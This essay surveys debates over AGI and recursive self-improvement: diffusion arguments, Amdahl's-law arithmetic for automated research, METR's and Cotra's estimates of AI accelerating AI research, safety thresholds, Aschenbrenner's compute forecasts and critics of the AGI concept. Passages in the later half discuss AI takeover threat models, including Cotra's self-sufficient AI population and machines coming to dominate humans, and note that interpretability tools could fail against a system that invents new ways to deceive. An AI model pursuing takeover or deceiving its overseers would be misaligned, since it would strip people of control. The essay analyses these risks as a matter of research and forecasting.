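Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about the economy on how technology spreads, rather than on definitions. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, which was remarkable because it continued for decades. Before AI can change an industry, companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize work, and governments have to adapt the law. If the department store bought an agent that never misread a letter, it would still have to decide how large a refund the agent could approve and who would be responsible for mistaken refunds. In the long run, the least productive sector would limit growth. For example, if delays in building permits were holding the economy back, cheaper research would help little.

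The AI Futures Project replies that AI spreads differently because people can use it without waiting for their employers. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their longer 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that such figures count people who use AI only occasionally. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

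Both sets of figures can be right. Total output depends more on hours of use than on the number of users, so slow diffusion is the more plausible account there. But the AI Futures Project's scenario needs rapid adoption mainly by the AI laboratories, the government and the military, not by hospitals or department stores. The laboratories are lightly regulated, know how to use AI better than anyone else, and can start using a new model before they sell it. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to slow AI research, the activity most likely to cause a sudden change.

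### From compilers to self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can help build better AI, and in their book they present this as the continuation of a long process of automation. The process began with compilers, and cloud services later cut the work of setting up a server from hours to a few clicks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could never have reached its present state without such automation, and that generative AI "pushes this one step further" by translating English into code. In Understanding AI, Lee adds that Meta used older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1.

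The history is accurate, but compilers improved AI only through people. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a survey of the field by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, proposes a stricter test. The change must last beyond the task at hand, and the improved system must take part in the next round of improvement. A better compiler made it quicker to write the next one, but programmers still had to supply the ideas. According to the survey, AI systems now meet the test only in some cases. One model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing from the same method or were damaged by it.

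Lee's suggestion that AGI will have little left to speed up conflicts with some simple arithmetic.

### How a steady cause can have a steep effect

Suppose a piece of research takes one year, and AI learns to do a share p of the work instantly. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The research is then faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − p)

This is a special case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

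| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed | Time for a former year's research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 12 months |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 75% | 4 | 3 months |
| 90% | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 99% | 100 | under 4 days |

If p rises by ten percentage points a year, research will be going twice as fast after five years, ten times as fast after nine, and a hundred times as fast after 9.9. Research speeds up sharply at the end, even though p rises steadily, because automation matters more when little other work is left. Automating one more point halves the remaining time when two points are left, but hardly changes it when fifty are left.

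When AI does 90% of the work, the other 10% is all that keeps research from going more than ten times as fast, so a system that could also do that part would have more effect than all the automation before it. This contradicts Lee's expectation that AGI would find little room for further acceleration. The AI Futures Project accepts that there will be no discontinuity but finds little comfort in that. It compares the curve of progress to Mount Everest, which also rises continuously, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The argument doesn't depend on intelligence itself having a sharp threshold.

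The formula assumes, however, that AI does its share in no time at all. If AI instead does that share s times as fast as people, the overall speed is

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With s = 10, automating 99% of the work makes research 9.2 times as fast, instead of 100 times. The curve gets steep only if AI is both very fast and can do nearly everything.

A faster start does not guarantee a runaway process either. Progress accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation also takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. The intervals would keep shrinking, and an infinite series of generations would take only four years in total. If each generation instead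 takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though each generation still doubles the speed of research.

### What keeps people and machines waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why AI could not speed up its own development without limit. Developers need computing power and money, and some abilities may require data from the real world. In the first formula, these limits keep p below 1. Suppose researchers' work takes up 80% of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes up the rest. Even if AI did all the researchers' work instantly, the project could go only five times as fast.

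They also worry that researchers concentrate too much on popular ideas, as happened when the field neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations, mentioned in their longer essay, found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI systems all learn from the same literature, they could make this worse by producing thousands of variations on the current method. But they could also make unfashionable ideas easier to try, which young researchers might avoid to protect their careers.

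*AGI is not a milestone* acknowledges that it could be wrong about self-improvement, which could lead to "some discontinuities in impact", though wide diffusion would still be slower. It therefore calls for early warning systems for self-improvement. It also says that AGI might exist long before recursive self-improvement, or the other way round.

This concession limits what follows from the title of their essay. Even if there is no moment when AI becomes general, there may still be a year or two in which the pace of research changes drastically. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to come out of it with abilities that make today's limits irrelevant. One milestone in its model is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The AI Futures Project reported that in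 the spring of 2026, after new measurements, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

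These figures cannot simply be used as p in the formula, because writing code is only part of research and someone may still have to direct and check what the AI writes. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much faster researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half their time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could not usefully produce more than twice as much code, because they could not do more than twice as much of everything else. But they produced eight times as much, so Kwa infers that they must have found ways to let code replace some of the other work, for instance by running more experiments and agonizing less over which one to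 run. In a standard economic model that allows this, a researcher's total output rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Some of the additional code may be padding. In an earlier METR experiment, developers allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for their tasks, though the estimate was very uncertain. People also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of their project. Kwa's central estimate is therefore about 2.5. It applies to researchers and not to the overall pace, which also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress grows with

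(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

By this formula, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress with the same chips.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems so well that one support team stopped holding office hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of their output. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once more than half the time. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, as the formula also predicts.

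### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

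Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

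Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers can examine the benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point, that AI caused the improvement. Still, METR took no payment for the work, and a doubling within about a year is much more than most people would have expected from another kind of compiler.

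Cotra (2026), who took no part in her METR colleagues' investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total has doubled to four and larger runs still contribute one, better methods must now contribute three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers have to work about nine times as fast to triple the supply of new methods. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because the easiest ideas have already been found.

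Anthropic's staff say that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which seems to agree, but such reports are weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people judge their own gains badly. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

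Experts also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. Kwa's figure is 3.5 times, and Cotra's is about ten. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast, and the company said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that speedup, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that fortyfold labour would much more than double progress. By Greenblatt's formula, it would make progress 7.6 times as fast. So even if researchers knew exactly how much AI helps them, they would still be very uncertain about how quickly AI will improve.

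An experiment by Epoch AI gives a reason to expect slower progress than Cotra does. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently discovered and that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best results achieved 15% of the gains of the human technique. This is an early result with a single technique, and inventing a new one is a demanding test. But the result fits OpenAI's observation that agents do little high-level planning. AI has taken over much of the building and running of experiments, but much less of the work of deciding which are worth running. Human judgement will limit the speed of progress unless agents learn to make these choices too, in which case the remaining limit will be computing power.

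The evidence so far supports Lee's view that AI research would accelerate without a jump at AGI, but it gives less support to the idea that the acceleration will be gentle. In the simple formula, a doubling of speed corresponds to p = 50%, where the curve is still fairly flat. Cotra warns in her subtitle that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that AI will take over the hardest parts of research about as readily as it took over coding. *Technical primer*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in late November, says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It adds that a faster pace could leave too little time to test new models and develop safeguards, for example against cyberattacks. A developer would face this problem even if most companies took decades to adopt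 its models.

### Thresholds that people could act on

Anthropic's safety policy already uses a milestone other than AGI. It sets a threshold at which AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, plausibly because AI has automated research. This is close to the early warning system that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is general.

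The threshold has not been easy to apply, however. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the private version of the report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator stood at 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When progress is smooth, a company can argue about which side of a threshold it is on, and here Anthropic also controls most of the data.

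Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a much later milestone, when a population of AI systems could keep its power stations and chips working and go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to AGI, a term she tries to avoid because she considers it too easy to water down. The population would need robots to mine quartz, make chips and repair other robots, and it would eventually have to invent new technology when its materials ran short.

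Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and a system that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself. The milestone depends on what people have built and automated as well as on what AI can do, so it resembles the impact definitions that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future, not just about the meaning of a word. The moment might still be hard to observe, because she expects a period in which a few people do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody knows whether it could manage without them.

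Cotra and Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in January 2026. Cotra thought it could happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands, or work for years without expensive repairs. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do. She expects companies to train AI on the factory workers' unwritten knowledge because automating that work would be profitable.

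They also discussed a weaker version, in which AI makes all the decisions and a small number of people wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them. Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee at one point put the number in the tens of millions, because somebody has to be there when a machine gets stuck at a mine in Chile or at any of the many other places like it.

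Building millions of robots requires factories and takes years, so the change would be gradual even if AI research became a hundred times faster. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might avoid the need for most of the robots by directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule that out, but he thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

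## What other histories do critics draw from the same facts?

When ENIAC's users gave up rewiring for coded instructions in 1948, they used more computation to save labour. Of the two, only computation was about to become very cheap. Telling the whole history of computing as a series of such trades gives a different explanation of why each rung of the ladder arrived when it did, and a different way to guess when the next one will come.

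### Computation in place of knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI that general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers planning a project of a few years tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. Soon after the project ends, computers are much faster, and a simpler method that can use the extra speed does better.

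Sutton argues from four cases that built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of chess. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves did the same in Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but deep networks use almost none of this and perform much better.

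A history based on computing power explains why expert systems did not lead to further progress, whereas the ladder only lets us note this in hindsight. MYCIN's rules came from specialists, and a faster computer could not produce more of them. AlexNet learned its own features, so its successors could learn better ones with more pictures and faster chips. This history also explains the long wait for deep learning, since researchers knew about backpropagation long before they had computers fast enough to exploit it.

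Instruction tuning fits Sutton's lesson less well, because it used contractors' judgement to make GPT-3 much more useful with little extra computation. Making GPT-3 somewhat larger would hardly have achieved the same. If Sutton is right, such heavy reliance on human judgement should not last, and developers of reasoning models have since replaced some of it with programs that check answers.

### Counting orders of magnitude

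Sutton's essay contains no forecast of AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner derived one from the growth of computation in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*. His unit is the order of magnitude, or OOM, which is a factor of ten. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation is worth one OOM, just like a computer ten times as powerful. If computing power grows by a factor C and algorithms become more efficient by a factor A, "effective compute" therefore grows by

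log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A

Aschenbrenner estimated that both factors grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which means each roughly tripled annually. He then compared the four years before GPT-4 with the four years after it.

| Growth in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | Forecast for 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

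Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. In his comparison, GPT-2 had the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size would lead to models as good as the best experts.

He also expected progress from a third source, "unhobbling", which meant removing models' obvious handicaps. Models of the time mostly answered with the first thing that came to mind, could not use a computer as people do, and had no long-term memory. GPT-4 could sustain a line of thought for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes at 100 tokens a minute. A model that could use millions of tokens would have the equivalent of months, about four OOMs more. A 2021 study of the board game Hex had found that 1.2 OOMs more computation during play could replace one OOM in training. If the same held for language models, those four extra OOMs of thinking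 would be worth about three more OOMs of training.

Aschenbrenner concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He defined AGI as a system that could do basically every job that people can do remotely, which leaves out the work of nurses and plumbers that the book's definition includes. Like the AI Futures Project, he expected automated researchers to speed up progress from there. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong, because developers were running out of text from the internet and might not find another way to keep models improving.

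The computing half of the forecast has held up well. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner also predicted that by 2027 a leading laboratory would be able to train a model as good as GPT-4 in a minute. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Jaeho Lee (2025) estimates that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site will be able to do over 225 such runs a month, or about one every three hours. Lee's figure covers only hardware. If algorithms also become 100 times as efficient, as Aschenbrenner expected, the site could do a run about every two minutes.

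Companies have not used all this capacity to train larger models on text, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in that kind of scaling. OpenAI and its rivals were short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. On Sutton's view, these are just more learning and search, whereas in the ladder model they are a change of method. In that model, the pause shows that the change mattered, because models kept improving while the old kind of scaling was paused.

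*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay series. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one was clearly wrong. The wrong one was that models whose weights anyone can download would fade. His predicted date for AGI is still a year away, but OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning in August 2026, so they could not yet replace researchers.

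A forecast that correctly dated a new rung from computation alone would favour this history over the ladder, but nobody has made one. Aschenbrenner came close when he wrote that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach models to plan and correct their own errors. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in much this way. Aschenbrenner could predict from counting orders of magnitude that models would improve a great deal, but not how they would improve. He based his prediction about RL on a list of things models could not do, much as Chollet had in 2023, and called this the hardest part of his forecast to quantify.

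Even so, progress up the ladder may track computation more closely than it tracks time. Aschenbrenner says that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a decade, while the largest training runs have grown by about 5 OOMs a decade since around 2010. At the Moore's law rate, the 54 years between Rosenblatt's paper and AlexNet amount to between 5 and 8 OOMs. Two more rungs came in the next ten years, one for every 2.5 OOMs at the faster rate. Rungs therefore arrived about eleven times as often per year after 2012 as before, but only two or three times as often per OOM. Three intervals are too few to establish a law, but growth in computing power would explain much of the burst after 2012, which a constant rate per year could not.

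The timing of AGI looks different if the number of rungs per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute matters. Aschenbrenner argues that people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. He expected effective compute to grow by more than 10 OOMs during the 2020s and much more slowly from the early 2030s, when companies could hardly spend a larger share of the world's income on chips and would already have made the easy improvements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points to a similar limit. The top laboratories have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they began with a small share of it. Once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as factories produce more, and AI companies' capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

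Someone who accepts this argument should expect AGI either within several years or possibly much later. That is a more specific claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's "serious long-term possibility", and the next few years will test it. Its weakest assumption is that each order of magnitude brings the same gain in ability. Scaling laws do not establish this, and "preschooler" and "high-school student" are loose comparisons, not measurements.

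### Generality by degrees, with a bad end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, yet they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that generality comes in degrees. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book, they explain that Deep Blue, the champion chess program of 1997, could not even play checkers. AlphaGo was more general, because a variant of its algorithm also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games, but it couldn't go to the shop for milk. Humans can do that and can also design moon rockets, although evolution never selected them for rocket design.

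Yudkowsky and Soares propose judging how general something is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. They imagine Alice and Beth, who have each moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the route from her house to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps lay out the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature theory of what separates the two kinds of learning, despite formal definitions such as Legg and Hutter's.

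Some rungs matter more or less on Yudkowsky and Soares's scale than on the ladder. Both scales show a large step between Deep Blue and AlphaGo, because machines took over much of the learning. InstructGPT is a full rung above GPT-3 on the ladder because it saves its users work, but it had learned hardly anything new about the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have little reason to count it. Continual learning would matter on both scales, and probably more on theirs.

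The two pairs of authors draw opposite lessons from gradual progress because they consider different consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no special level of ability would suddenly transform the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could come to dominate humans without crossing any special level. Our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, but their descendants fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. In this view, a difference of degree in the ability to learn was enough to put humans in charge of other species. If machines surpassed humans by a similar margin, they could be in charge of us, whether or not anyone noticed when they overtook us.

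The comparison does not show how fast this would happen. People with roughly modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built cities, let alone rockets, and they needed language and stored knowledge to build either. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that a machine would also need institutions, equipment and permission before its abilities gave it power, though Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it would start with everything people have already written down.

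An AI that learned unfamiliar, open-ended work from less experience than a person needs would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. It would also be evidence against the judgement that we are not very high up the ladder, which rests on the idea that such learning takes years of real use. So far, researchers have seen AI learn this efficiently only in small closed worlds such as the games of ARC-AGI-3. Agents did much worse in the tests of learning on the job, though those tests did not include the newest models.

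### The argument for a threshold

Some people who share this fear of advanced AI do believe in a line between general and non-general systems. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between".

The argument starts from Turing's universal machine. A computer is either universal or not, so at least one important ability is all-or-nothing. The post then argues that human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form concepts for chess strategies, markets or subatomic particles, and when their memory is too small they use pen and paper. But new concepts are useless to a mind that can't make plans with them. An animal finds out whether a new fruit is good by eating it, whereas a person who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can work out that the centre square is a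 good place to start before playing a game. The post attributes this to a planning procedure that can work with any concept the mind has just formed. A system either has such a procedure or doesn't, so its abilities should jump when it gets one, though perhaps only after it has learned to use it.

If this is right, safety research on today's models may not apply to later systems. For example, a tool that finds the part of a model responsible for deception would fail on a system that could invent a new way to deceive. Developers might also not notice when a system becomes general, because it would at first rely mostly on its old methods and look like a very good system of the old kind.

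The first commenter below the post drew the opposite lesson from the analogy with Turing. The commenter argued that the threshold for universality is extremely low, since some very simple machines meet it, and that no useful threshold lies above it. Computers passed the universality threshold decades ago, and people have since combined them with planning programs in many ways without producing a great leap. According to the commenter, the real gains came from better knowledge, better algorithms and more memory. Playing strategy games, using language and making art all once seemed to need some core of generality, but engineers achieved each with more ordinary techniques. The commenter thought that humans outdid other animals because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge over many generations, so the explanation doesn't require a special planning procedure.

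The post's author answered that language would be useless without that procedure, and added that people can work out how an octopus solves its problems, while an octopus cannot work out how people solve theirs. The commenter thought that other animals also form abstract ideas, and that culture alone was the simpler explanation. The exchange ended with the two agreeing only that the question was empirical.

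The history of computing supports the commenter's view. Machines became universal on rung 2, and four rungs of gradual improvement followed. This removes most of the support the analogy was supposed to give for a second threshold, for planning, though it doesn't disprove one. Another reader suggested a compromise, a geometric series in which each term is r times the one before. Its sum is proportional to 1 / (1 − r), the same formula as for automated research, so effects can grow very rapidly as r approaches 1 even if their cause changes gradually.

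If a whole class of failures vanished between one model and the next, that would indicate a threshold. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a 2025 post that develops the same view, describes language models as "sleepwalking" because they fall for slightly altered riddles that a person could solve in a minute or two, yet complete tasks that would take a person much longer. The post gives an 80% chance that language models will never become AGI and won't even be able to automate research on themselves, a 10% chance that they will suddenly "wake up", which would be the threshold, and a 5% chance that they are already generally intelligent.

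Nobody has observed such an awakening. The closest thing is the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, but those scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Neither METR's software tasks nor Narayanan's reliability measurements show a comparable jump.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test for the threshold view. The 2025 post had allowed for such results. It argued that models can use far more information at once than a mathematician and draw on many more obscure theorems, so they might automate formal proof without ever inventing something like probability theory. By that reasoning, even proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a model is an AGI. But the 2023 post claimed that any system below the threshold would be useless for intellectual progress, and the 2026 results make that claim untenable. Either today's models are below the threshold and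 systems below it can be extremely useful, or they are above it and crossing it was much less dramatic than the post predicted.

### No ladder to AGI

Other critics object to the term at the top of the ladder, AGI. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), summarize their case against AGI in a short article, *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They call the term vague in ways that suit whoever is using it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no one-sentence definition. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter, but its leaked agreement with Microsoft used a more exact test: whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

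Hanna and Bender see the history behind the rungs largely as one of advertising. In their account, the term "AI" once inspired awe, marketing departments overused it until it lost that effect, and "AGI" replaced it. They describe a chatbot as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words. They argue that talk of AGI makes such a program seem able to fill gaps in social services or solve climate change, and gives politicians a reason to spend public money on data centres and delay regulation. They advise readers who hear a promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

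The political criticism can be right even if the technical description is too narrow. In training, GPT-3 learned only to predict words, yet it could also sort the department store's letters. The ladder concerns what people can do with a program after training, which is a different question from what the program does during training.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case to other researchers in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The paper's sixteen authors include people at Google and the AI company Hugging Face. It lists six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is the false impression that everyone who uses the term means the same thing. Another is that vague goals lead to bad experiments, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. The paper also describes a "goal lottery", in which luck or money decides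 which goals researchers adopt. It recalls that companies once invested heavily in expert systems while deep learning was out of favour, and that deep learning recovered partly because suitable chips happened to be available. The ladder of generality instead makes expert systems and deep learning look like successive stages of progress.

The trap most closely related to the ladder is "generality debt". Someone who buys a flexible tool can put off deciding what it is for, but the delay causes problems later. The store's manager could buy an agent because it can handle any letter, without ever deciding who is entitled to a refund for a missing sofa. The agent would then decide each case according to whatever is usual in its training data.

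Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. These include the variety of tasks a system can do, success on data it has not seen, the variety of its inputs, and the ability to accept problems stated in a general language, an idea that two researchers described in 1965. The ladder arguably puts improvements in several of these on a single scale. A stored program lets a machine do any task that someone can program, pretraining widens the variety of tasks a single model can do, and instruction tuning lets people state problems in English.

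Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the criticism as it applies to the rungs, because they say what the rungs measure. Their answer is weaker for AGI, at the top of the ladder, but they don't treat AGI as a milestone either, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite them as allies on the poor quality of much AI research. The history would hardly have to change if one kept all six rungs and dropped AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article from Georgia Tech's school of public policy in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, goes further and treats AGI as an unscientific myth, which its subtitle calls an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what intelligence is. If intelligence is an inner state in which a mind raises and resolves doubts,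 a machine could produce all the outward signs of it without being intelligent. The essay calls instead for clear descriptions of what machines do. The ladder is one attempt at such a description, and it makes no claims about inner states.

However, AGI could be possible even if its definition is vague at the edges, just as some men are bald even though people disagree about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. If AI systems one day did nearly all the work that people now do for pay, people would lose their jobs whether or not there was an agreed definition of AGI. The critics have a stronger case when they say that AGI is a poor goal. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77% of respondents to a poll by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, preferred prioritizing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly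 pursuing AGI. That answer is about what researchers should work on, and someone could give it while expecting AGI within ten years.

Evidence could also show that the rungs are an illusion. Hanna studies the people who label and write the data behind AI systems, and the ladder leaves out their hours because it measures only the user's effort. If the total paid human work behind each new ability, including that of contractors who write examples and engineers who build practice tasks, had not fallen since 2012, the apparent rise in generality would mostly be a shift of work from users to people they don't see. Outsiders can't calculate this total without the companies' records. Recent models have improved fastest where developers can train on checkable answers, which gives the suspicion some support. The evidence against it includes Astra's success at games that nobody had prepared it for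 and a model that moves on to the next open problem in mathematics after a single prompt.
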